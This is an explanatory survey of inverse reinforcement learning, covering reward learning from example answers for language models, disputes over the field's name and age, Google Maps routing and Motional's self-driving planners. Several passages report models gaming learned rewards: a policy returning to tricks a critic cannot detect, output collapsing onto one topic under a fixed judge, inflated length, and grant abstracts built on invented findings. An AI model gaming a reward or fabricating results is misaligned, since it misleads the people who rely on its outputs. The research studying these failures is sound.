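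## Learning rewards for language models from example answers, 2018 to 2026

Comparisons and rubrics both require a person or a model to judge answers. For many kinds of writing, large numbers of good examples already exist, such as published poems, grant proposals and popular answers on question-and-answer websites. Developers normally fine-tune a model on such examples by training it to predict them word by word. With IRL, they can instead infer a reward from the examples and train the model to maximise it.

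### Text as a trajectory

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, including the user's prompt, and the action is the next token. If the state is "The capital of France is" and the action is "Paris", the next state is "The capital of France is Paris". A finished answer is a trajectory, and the model's probabilities for the next token are its policy.

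Fine-tuning on example answers is therefore behavioural cloning, and it has cloning's weakness. During training the model continues text written by the demonstrator, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers who work on text generation call this mismatch exposure bias.

Classical IRL needs to know where every action would have led. Unlike in driving or robotics, nobody has to estimate this for text, because adding a token always produces the old text plus that token. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that these transitions are deterministic and "can be ignored". This is true of a single answer, but in a conversation the model cannot predict the user's next message with certainty.

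The number of possible trajectories is still a problem. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which allows about 10¹⁰² answers of 20 tokens. Nobody can add up the exponentiated rewards of all of them, so an algorithm has to estimate the sum from a sample, as guided cost learning did with robot motions, or avoid needing it.

### Early attempts and a cheap correction to cloning

Shi and colleagues applied maximum entropy IRL to text almost unchanged. One small network gave every word a reward, and another generated the text. Training alternated between raising the reward of human text relative to generated text and updating the generator on the new reward. On artificial sequences from a known source, the generated text had an average negative log probability of 6.91 under that source, compared with 9.04 for cloning and 5.75 for real sequences (lower is better). The best earlier adversarial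 method scored 7.04, so most of the gain over cloning was not specific to IRL. The generator also had to start from a cloned policy. *TextGAIL* (2020) used the classifier from adversarial imitation to give one reward to the whole text instead of one to each word.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a version that needs no generated text at all. They worked at Google DeepMind and started from an existing method called inverse soft Q-learning. Apart from scaling, the loss for each token is

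−log π(a | s) + λ [ V(s) + log π(a | s) − γV(s′) ]²

The first term is the cloning loss. The bracketed expression is the reward that the model implicitly gives the token, according to the soft value equations of maximum causal entropy. The method therefore trains a policy to predict the examples well while keeping its implied rewards small. With λ = 0, it is ordinary fine-tuning.

The model needs no extra network for V, the value of the text so far. A language model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. With two possible tokens, scores of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 88 and 12 per cent, and so do scores of 5 and 3. Cloning doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores, so Wulfmeier and colleagues use that level to represent V.

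They tested the method on summarising, translation and school mathematics, using T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and a PaLM 2 model. It performed about as well as cloning or slightly better, and its answers were more varied. On the largest T5 model, each training update took about 1.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 for cloning. Generating text for an adversarial method would have added about 1.8 seconds. Adversarial imitation worked on T5 only when it started from a cloned model, and it was very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2.

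When Wulfmeier and colleagues added some of the model's own text to the training data, the model's task performance barely improved. They attribute this to the fact that a language model cannot take back a wrong word, so it has little to learn about recovery, unlike a driver who can steer back after drifting towards the edge of the road. The added text did improve the implied reward. For summaries of Reddit posts, the reward's rank correlation with a standard measure of quality was 0.64, compared with about zero for a reward taken from a cloned model. In mathematics, the correlation was only 0.17.

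### Learning the reward and the policy together

Zeng and colleagues ask why developers learn rewards from comparisons but not from example answers, which are also evidence of what people want. They describe a method that learns a policy and a reward together from examples alone. It looks for the reward r that maximises

E[ log π_r(y | x) ]

where the average is over example answers y to prompts x, and π_r is the best policy for r, given the usual penalty, of size β, for drifting from the reference model π_ref.

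Fine-tuning maximises the same likelihood, but without requiring the policy to be the best one for some reward. To increase the likelihood, the learner has to raise the reward of the example answers and lower the reward of the model's own, much as maximum entropy IRL compares observed feature totals with expected ones. In practice the algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. It pairs each example answer with an answer from the current model, treats the example as the winner, and fits the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss.
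2. It trains the policy by reinforcement learning on the new reward, with the same penalty.

The algorithm is close to reinforcement learning from human feedback, except that no person makes the comparisons and the two steps repeat. It assumes that the example answer is always better than the model's, which becomes less likely as the model improves.

Requiring the policy to be optimal for some reward makes no difference if the reward can be any function. The formula behind direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows that the reward β log(π/π_ref) makes π the best policy, as long as the reference model gives some probability to every answer that π can produce. Every such policy is therefore optimal for some reward, and perfect training would give the same result as fine-tuning. Any advantage over fine-tuning has to come from limits on the reward or from how imperfect training works.

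Zeng and colleagues expect joint learning to generalise better, partly because of the quadratic penalty for compounding errors in cloning. Foster and colleagues' work on cloning weakened that argument, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that cloning need not get worse over long tasks. But they add that this guarantee requires minimising the loss exactly, which is not possible with neural networks, and that they know of no study of how the remaining error affects performance.

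Their experiment gives more direct evidence. They started from a version of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned on a large set of example conversations. It scored 5.37 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions. One round of joint learning on the same conversations raised the score to 6.33, and a second raised it to 6.60. Self-play fine-tuning, a related method that uses DPO's formula to avoid a separate reward model, reached 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after two. Ordinary fine-tuning had evidently left some useful information in the examples unused.

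### Reasoning without an answer checker

Example answers often leave out the working. A published poem comes without the poet's plan, and an answer key may give only the final number. A reasoning model writes out its thinking, z, before its answer, y, so the probability that it gives the example answer is a sum over everything it might have thought:

π(y | x) = Σ over z of π(z, y | x)

Fine-tuning would have to maximise this sum, which has too many terms to compute. With a reward for answers, the model can instead generate different lines of thought and learn from the scores.

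Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, train a model this way with a method called RARO. The reward comes from a critic that tries to distinguish the demonstrator's answer from the model's. One language model plays both roles:

1. As the policy, it writes 16 attempts at each question, each with reasoning and an answer.
2. As the critic, it reads the question, the demonstrator's answer and one of the policy's answers, without being told which is which. It reasons about them, then picks the one it believes is the demonstrator's or declares a tie.
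3. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The critic earns 1 for picking the demonstrator's answer and 0.55 for a tie, so it does best to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55 per cent sure.
4. Reinforcement learning improves both roles at once, using an algorithm called GRPO, which makes attempts that scored above the average for their question more likely.

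Half of the critic's training pairs contain answers that the policy produced earlier in training. Without these older answers, the policy returns to tricks that the critic can no longer detect.

The tests used Qwen2.5 models, which do not write out long reasoning by default. In Countdown, the model must make 24 from four given numbers. DeepMath is a collection of mathematics problems. In the poetry task, the model writes a poem from a short description, and GPT-5 judges whether it is better than a published poem. The table shows accuracy for the first two tasks and the win rate for poetry.

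| Task and model size | Before training | Fine-tuning | DPO | RARO | Training with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0% | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | – |

In Countdown, the model learned to search. Given 19, 11, 48 and 6, it rejected 19 attempts before it reached 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)) = 24. A reasoning model cannot delete a mistake, but it can detect one and try something else before it answers. This partly restores the ability to recover from mistakes, which plain text generation lacks. Raising the model's limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens increased its accuracy to 61.3 per cent, while the fine-tuned model stayed at 40.7 per cent.

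The DeepMath result is weaker evidence about tasks without a checker than it seems. The "demonstration" is only the correct final answer, and the critic sees it next to the model's answer, so it can do most of a checker's job by noticing whether the two match. Poetry is closer to the intended use. The model improved much over fine-tuning there, but it still lost three times out of four, and the judge was another language model.

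The critic, which behavioural cloning does not produce, can still be used after training to choose among a model's answers. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic picked one by knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 57.8 to 68.4 per cent.

The method is delicate, however. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, RARO scored 41.3 per cent on DeepMath, compared with 35.7 per cent for fine-tuning. Its score fell to 35.4 per cent without the stock of old answers and to 35.9 per cent when the critic did not reason first, so it needed both components to do clearly better than fine-tuning. During poetry training, the rewards of both the policy and the critic oscillated.

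### A larger judge

A year later, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues at Edison Scientific, a San Francisco company, published *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026). Their method, reinforced adversarial learning, uses a separate judge, which can be much larger than the model it trains.

Their judge receives a question and a single answer, but not the reasoning or a correct answer for comparison. It estimates the probability that the answer came from the reference set rather than the model, and this probability is the model's only reward. The judge learns by ordinary supervised classification and the model learns through GRPO. If the judge becomes too accurate, the program pauses the judge's training to give the model time to improve.

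Bou and colleagues first chose three tasks with exact answers so they could compare the judge with a checker. The models and judges came from the Qwen3 family. In the chemistry task, the model converts SMILES, a way of writing molecules as text, into a chemical formula.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Checker | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 93.8% | 86.1% (0.6 billion parameters) | 94.9% (4 billion) |
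| Countdown, written as code | 44.9% | 85.8% | 71.8% (1.7 billion) | 87.8% (32 billion) |
| SMILES to formula | 94.5% | 67.9% | 77.3% (8 billion) | 81.6% (32 billion) |

A good judge can evidently replace a checker, although the models with learned rewards trained for longer, and their lead on the first two tasks is within the margin of error. In chemistry the judge had a real advantage, probably because it gives partial credit. If a model makes four wrong attempts at a question, a checker gives each 0, so none is above average and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. If a judge gives them 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the model still learns which attempt was most promising. On all three tasks, the larger judges tended to give higher scores to wrong answers that were closer to the right one.

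Fine-tuning beat every other method by a wide margin in chemistry but failed almost completely at multiplication, where the examples give the product without the intermediate steps. This suggests that learning a reward is worth the effort mainly when it is hard to learn how to reach an answer from the answer alone.

The judge has to keep learning as the model trains. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts of research papers, using only biomedical abstracts as references but not mentioning this in the prompt. With a judge that trained alongside it, the model learned to write varied biomedical abstracts. They also tried Claude Haiku 4.5 as a fixed judge, told it that the real abstracts were biomedical, and showed it one each time. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of the model's 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters.

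The hardest task was to write an abstract for a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health, given only the proposal's title. The model had 32 billion parameters and the judge 235 billion. Biomedical researchers then had to tell a generated abstract from a real one.

| Writer of the abstract | Human evaluators fooled | AI evaluators fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |
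| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Trained model | 55% | 35% |

Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so the human evaluators could not tell the trained model's abstracts from real ones. But they were also fooled 44 per cent of the time by abstracts the same model wrote before this training, and with margins of error of about nine percentage points, the improvement is uncertain. The change is clearer with the AI evaluators, which the earlier abstracts fooled at most 4 per cent of the time. The other companies' models also had no training on grant abstracts.

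A judge that rewards abstracts for resembling real proposals will also reward convincing fabrication. The hypotheses in the later abstracts were based on preliminary findings that the model must have invented, since it had only a title to work from. As a next step, Bou and colleagues suggest giving both the model and the judge real results.

### A reward that people can read

A judge with 235 billion parameters is not a compact description of what it rewards. Cai and colleagues' critic has the same problem, because although it writes out its reasons, it may reward very different answers at different stages of training. Such rewards are of little use to anyone who wants IRL to reveal a goal.

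Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, returned to hand-chosen features, which Abbeel and Ng had used in 2004. Their method, PARED, describes each response by eight numbers. Two are scores from 1 to 10 that another language model gives the response for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the rest record its length and mixture of topics. A logistic classifier learns to tell example responses from the model's own, using the eight features, their squares and their products. This gives 44 weights, which a person can inspect. The products let one feature's effect on the reward depend on another feature, as in the simulation where speeding was bad only near the police.

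The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that a response is one of the example answers. Reinforcement learning trains the model to increase this reward, and the program regularly refits the classifier to the model's latest responses.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters answered adults and children differently. Each audience had its own classifier, trained on half of 4,000 examples. The table shows how often another language model preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's, excluding ties.

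| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 79.0% |
| PARED only | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO with the examples as winners | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |

PARED worked best when applied after fine-tuning. Simply maximising helpfulness and harmlessness at that stage made the model worse, so the way the examples combined the features mattered. With only 500 examples, PARED alone reached 64.6 per cent, compared with 57.9 per cent for fine-tuning.

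When Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier only once, the fine-tuned model's responses grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens on average, and its win rate was only 58.1 per cent. The classifier came to rate the model's responses as more typical of the examples than the examples themselves. The readable weights also helped to explain this failure, because they strongly favoured longer responses for both audiences. Refitting the classifier during training kept responses at about 650 tokens. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, giving a win rate of 83.7 per cent even with a fixed classifier.

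The results were less consistent elsewhere. On a Gemma model, PARED raised the win rate after fine-tuning from 50.1 to 61.8 per cent, but maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly reached 75.9 per cent. Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 and another language model wrote the examples, so the experiments do not test imitation of humans. Wiliński and colleagues warn that part of the gain may reflect the judge's preference for a certain style or length.

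### Checkers, comparisons and cost

If a reliable checker exists, it is usually the better choice because it gives the right reward from the first step. A critic is still being trained while the model learns from its output. Each training step with RARO took 15 to 32 per cent longer than with a checker, and training on Countdown also took more steps. Bou and colleagues sometimes used judges much larger than the model being trained, though the judges are not needed after training. Their training on grant abstracts was also unstable, and performance repeatedly dropped and then recovered.

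However, a checker misses any fault it does not test for. Zeng and colleagues report that an early version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, began to mix languages in its answers when trained only on automatic checks. Its developers corrected this with later training on examples and preferences. A learned judge can also supplement a checker. In chemistry, multiplying the judge's reward by the checker's raised accuracy from 67.9 to 77.6 per cent, but doing so made no significant difference on multiplication problems or Countdown.

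The advantage of comparisons is that they can improve a model beyond its examples. A reward learned from examples alone gives no further direction once the model matches them. A single reward model can learn from both examples and comparisons, since both can use the Bradley-Terry loss. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, a reward model trained on both chose the better answer 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 71.2 per cent for one trained on comparisons alone.

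These experiments used research models with at most 32 billion parameters, and none of the researchers reports that a laboratory has used IRL to train a released language model. Some laboratories may have done this without disclosing it.

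## Is the field recent or established?

IRL is still experimental for language models. Several authors have called the whole field new, although they did not all mean the same thing by "new".

In 2018 Arora and Doshi wrote in their survey that IRL was "relatively new". In the version published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2021, they changed this to "an emerging area". That version also describes "a vast collection of foundational methods", which is more than one would expect of an emerging area.

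In January 2020 Quanta Magazine reported that researchers were developing "an entirely new method of programming beneficial machines". The phrase refers to Russell's proposal that machines should start out uncertain about what people want, not to IRL, which the same article dates to 1998. According to Quanta, Russell connected the two ideas after 2014, while discussing IRL with the philosopher Nick Bostrom at a meeting in the German foreign ministry.

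Control engineers have made a similar remark about their side of the subject. In the preface to their 2022 book *Inverse Optimal Control and Inverse Noncooperative Dynamic Game Theory*, Molloy, Inga Charaja and colleagues write that their topics "have emerged relatively recently in data-driven problems". The restriction to data-driven problems matters because Kalman used no data. Molloy and colleagues add that before 2018 leading control journals had published almost nothing on inferring objectives from observed behaviour. Obermayer and Muckler's 1965 attempt need not contradict this, because it was a contractor's report for NASA. The publisher, however, placed the book in a series that, by its own description, generally covers "more mature areas of the subject".

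Authors also disagree about who started the field. Adams, Cody and Beling write in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (2022) that Russell first proposed the concept in 1998. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes, Abueg and colleagues trace it to Kalman's work in 1964 and treat "inverse optimal control" and "structural estimation" as earlier names for the same problem.

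### The dispute over the name

Drew Bagnell, who helped to develop maximum margin planning and DAgger, prefers the older name "inverse optimal control" and calls "inverse reinforcement learning" somewhat misleading (*An Invitation to Imitation*, 2015).

The objection concerns what the learner knows about the environment. In optimal control, an engineer knows how the system responds to each action and calculates the best rule. In reinforcement learning, as Bagnell uses the term, the agent doesn't know this and has to learn by trial and error. Most methods for inferring rewards assumed that the environment was known. Ng and Russell gave their first algorithms the exact transition probabilities, and maximum margin planning worked on a map. Bagnell thought such methods should be called inverse optimal control because they solved optimal control in reverse. He also wanted to connect researchers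 to the control literature going back to Kalman.

He was right about most of the methods that existed in the 2000s. The objection applies less to guided cost learning and adversarial imitation, both from 2016. "Inverse reinforcement learning" is a fair description of these methods because the learner practises in an environment without being given its rules.

According to Adams and colleagues, IRL and inverse optimal control began separately. Control theorists cared more about stability than optimality, and they started from a control-Lyapunov function rather than demonstrations. This function measures how far a system is from its target, and a controller can always reduce it. They treated it as if it were the value function of an optimal controller. In 2012 Aghasadeghi and others used recorded trajectories instead, and Adams and colleagues regard the two names as interchangeable for work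 from then on. *From inverse optimal control to inverse reinforcement learning* (Ab Azar, Shahmansoorian and Davoudi, 2020) treats IRL as a modern branch of inverse optimal control.

Arora and Doshi use yet another definition. They describe inverse optimal control as the search for a function from states to actions, which need not involve recovering any reward. Kalman did nearly the opposite, since he started with such a function and looked for the costs. Because of this distinction, Arora and Doshi's survey does not review inverse optimal control. It therefore omits most of the older work, which makes the field look younger than it would under Bagnell's definition.

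A new name can also make older work harder to find, since a search for "inverse reinforcement learning" will return nothing from before 1998. Engineers and computer scientists also use different vocabulary, so a reader who does find an older paper may not recognise the problem. Russell had cited the economists, but their methods were slow to reach machine learning. Hotz and Miller's shortcut took 24 years, and the proof that Rust's algorithm is equivalent to maximum causal entropy IRL came 34 years after Rust's paper.

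Some of the control literature now treats the two names as synonyms. *Data-driven inverse optimal control for continuous-time nonlinear systems* (Asl, Le and Uchibe, 2026) refers to "inverse optimal control, also known as inverse reinforcement learning". Another 2026 paper uses both names in its title. *Inverse optimal output tracking for continuous-time linear systems* (Mo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks for the weights on a linear system's state variables that make a given control law optimal. This is close to the question Kalman answered in 1964, except that the system has to follow a moving target.

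### Recent compared with what?

The age of IRL depends on whether one dates the field from its question, its name or its methods. The next table lists IRL's dates alongside those of the two main alternatives.

| | Behavioural cloning | IRL | Preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early mathematical work | – | 1963–64: Bellman and Kalaba; Kalman | 1952: Bradley and Terry's model of comparisons |
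| Early machine learning work | 1989–91: ALVINN | 2000: Ng and Russell | 2011–12: Akrour's and Wilson's groups |
| Neural networks | 1989–91: ALVINN | 2015–16: deep maximum entropy IRL and guided cost learning | 2017: Christiano and colleagues |
| Large-scale use | 2022: first stage of InstructGPT | 2023: Google Maps | 2022: later stages of InstructGPT |

As a branch of machine learning, IRL is about ten years younger than behavioural cloning and about ten years older than preference learning. The mathematical question it studies is several decades old.

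IRL took longer than preference learning to reach large-scale use. Preference learning went from its first robot experiments to InstructGPT in about 11 years, while IRL took 23 years to go from Ng and Russell's grid experiments to a published test on a worldwide road network. One reason is that most IRL algorithms have to solve the forward problem (finding the best behavior for a given reward), at least roughly, every time they adjust the reward.

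The methods in practical use were developed after the field got its name, but they are no longer new. The mapping and driving systems described below both combine maximum entropy IRL, introduced in 2008, with neural networks. Most of the methods for language models date from the 2020s.

### Surveys, textbooks and courses

Several surveys of IRL had appeared by 2022. Adams and colleagues cite one from 2012 by Zhifei and Meng Joo. Arora and Doshi's followed in 2018, a Chinese journal published *Methodologies for Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in 2019, and Ab Azar and colleagues published a historical review in 2020. IRL is also part of the subject of *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a 179-page monograph by Osa, Pajarinen, Bagnell, Abbeel and colleagues.

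Adams and colleagues consider the basic IRL algorithms "extremely well developed". But they say the extensions, which relax the usual assumptions or deal with several agents at once, need more work before IRL can be widely applicable.

University teachers treat that core as standard material. Students at Brown University in 2024 learned Abbeel and Ng's algorithm with its performance guarantee, and then maximum entropy IRL. The slide introducing the maximum entropy assumption, that trajectories with high rewards are exponentially more likely, includes the question "Is this reasonable?" The 2026 Stanford robotics textbook explains IRL alongside behavioural cloning. In these courses and books, IRL is a topic within robotics, reinforcement learning or imitation learning.

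The dispute over the name also appears in teaching materials. The title slide of the University of Washington's *Inverse Optimal Control* (2020) gives the newer name in brackets under the title and credits many of the slides to Bagnell. A draft textbook, *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, includes Bagnell's essay as the chapter *An Invitation to Imitation* and changes "I prefer" to "We prefer" in the footnote about the name.

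### Choosing routes in Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to routes worldwide, as Ziebart's team had done with the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Their road network had 200 million states, compared with about 300,000 in Pittsburgh, and they trained on 110 million routes. The routes came from Google Maps users who had navigation switched on, with identifying information removed.

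Route-finding suits IRL particularly well because the destination keeps changing. A cloned policy would need to specify the right turn at every junction for every possible destination. A table of those turns would be 200 million times larger than one that held a single reward for each turn. With IRL, Google can calculate the rewards once and store them. When someone asks for directions, an ordinary search algorithm finds the route with the highest total reward. The old argument that a reward transfers to new situations clearly holds here, since the roads stay the same and only the destination changes.

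The difficulty was the amount of computation. Barnes and colleagues reduced it with receding horizon inverse planning, which combines maximum entropy IRL with the faster maximum margin planning. For the first H steps away from the driver's actual route, the method considers all the options, as maximum entropy IRL does. Beyond that, it assumes the driver takes the best remaining route.

Setting H to 0 gives a version of maximum margin planning, setting it to 1 gives a form of Bayesian IRL, and setting it to infinity gives maximum entropy IRL. Setting H to 10 gave the best results and made training 70 per cent faster than with maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may also plan this way, thinking carefully about the next few turns and only roughly about the rest.

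They tested the methods in nine metropolitan areas before training the best one on worldwide data. The table shows how often the suggested route matched the traveller's route exactly. "Two-wheelers" are vehicles such as mopeds and scooters.

| Method | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties, for example for U-turns | 42.7% | 44.8% |
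| Maximum margin planning, simple reward | 42.4% | 46.9% |
| Maximum entropy IRL, simple reward | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Maximum entropy IRL, large reward model | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| Receding horizon method, large reward model | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The simple reward is a weighted sum of road features. The large model adds a neural network and a separate parameter for every connection in the road network, for a total of 360 million parameters. The larger model produced most of the improvement over the 2008 form of maximum entropy IRL. The new algorithm added only a fraction of a percentage point in accuracy, but it greatly reduced computing time.

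On the worldwide network, the share of exact matches for driving rose from 42.8 per cent with the hand-tuned penalties to 49.6 per cent, which Google reports as a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. This is a substantial improvement on a system that engineers had already tuned, but the suggested route still differed from the driver's on about half of the trips. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, also describes a gain of 24.1 per cent for two-wheelers as global, but the research paper had no worldwide data for them, so that figure must come from the smaller test.

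The 360 million numbers may not all represent preferences. In Nottingham, Google's map data treated a road as private because it had a gate. The gate was almost never closed and drivers regularly used the road, so the system learned to give the road a large positive reward. This reward corrected an error in the map. That is useful for directions, but it shows how far a learned reward can be from a description of what people want. A number learned for one road also cannot help with a road built later, so the system would have to rely on the general part of the model for the new road.

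The choice of data also raises doubt, because the travellers had navigation switched on and Google's own suggestions had probably influenced some of the routes the system learned from. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment, since Google cannot release the trips for privacy reasons.

In September 2023, Barnes reported improvements for users in live A/B experiments, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. He did not say whether Google had adopted the learned rewards for everyone.

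### Driving in Las Vegas

Route-finding leaves the driving to a person. Motional, a self-driving car company, has used IRL to help control the car itself. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system called DriveIRL, which they say was the first to use IRL to drive in dense city traffic. It works in three stages:

1. A hand-written program proposes about 50 to 150 trajectories for the next few seconds, from hard braking to moderate acceleration.
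2. A safety filter, also hand-written, removes any that could lead to a collision if the car ahead braked hard.
3. A neural network scores the rest, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

IRL trains only the network in the third stage, using the maximum entropy method on 556 hours of driving by skilled drivers. The sum over all possible trajectories, which Finn's robot had to estimate by trial and error, now has at most about 150 terms, so a computer can calculate it directly. But the car can never do better than the best trajectory on the list.

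Like Pomerleau with ALVINN, Phan-Minh and colleagues had to add examples of recovering from mistakes, so they randomly shifted the car's starting position during training. Engineers still chose the network's inputs, although the network learned how to weight them. When the researchers removed the predicted time to a collision from those inputs, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.1 to 5.5 per cent.

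On the Las Vegas Strip, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route without the safety filter, and for 6.9 miles of 8.5 with it. A safety driver had to take over in places the system was not meant to handle, such as construction zones. The safety driver also intervened twice because the car behaved badly, both times without the filter. This is encouraging, but 19.5 miles are far too few to show that a car is safe.

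A later Motional system, TreeIRL, relies less on learning. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) says that DriveIRL had inherited some of the safety problems of imitation learning, and that most of its proposed trajectories were unsuitable for most situations. TreeIRL replaces the fixed list with Monte Carlo tree search, the type of search AlphaGo used, which simulates promising sequences of actions and explores the best ones further. A network trained by IRL on 1,360 hours of driving then picks the most human-like result.

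Motional's engineers wrote by hand the reward that the search uses to judge which sequences are promising. It penalises collisions, following too closely, discomfort and departures from the speed limit, with weights from 0.05 to 10. So although the system has IRL in its name, it still relies on a hand-written reward for safety and progress, and uses the learned one mainly to make the ride feel natural. This division is reasonable because recordings of good drivers contain very few near-collisions to learn from.

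Tomov and colleagues tested TreeIRL on more than 7,000 simulated scenarios and over 500 miles of roads around Las Vegas, and found it had the best overall balance of safety, progress and comfort among the planners they compared. Both Motional systems only had to follow a lane and choose a speed, much less than a robotaxi has to do. Tomov and colleagues still wrote in 2025 that IRL "promises to address the reward design problem", 27 years after Russell's abstract.

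### People and animals

Biology was one of Russell's original reasons for proposing IRL, but the best-known examples of inferring goals from behaviour have mostly involved people. Arora and Doshi cite two studies, by Baker and others and by Ullman and others, that model an observer's inference of a person's goal as planning in reverse. They also cite robots that used recordings of pedestrians to learn how to move through a crowd without collisions. They say this work came closer to Russell's aim of modelling animal behaviour, although it studied people. Barnes and colleagues list two medical and biological uses from 2019, in sepsis treatment and the control of gene networks.

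The control engineers Molloy and colleagues trace their 2022 book partly to a project that Boeing and the Australian Research Council funded in 2013. The project aimed to find out whether natural behaviour, such as the agile manoeuvres of birds, could guide the design of autonomous aircraft. The book is mainly about the mathematics of inferring objectives, including the conditions under which the data are sufficient to determine them.

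Those conditions matter more to a biologist than to Google. Google can use any set of rewards that produces good directions, but a biologist who wants to know why a bird turns needs to rule out the other rewards that would explain the same flight.
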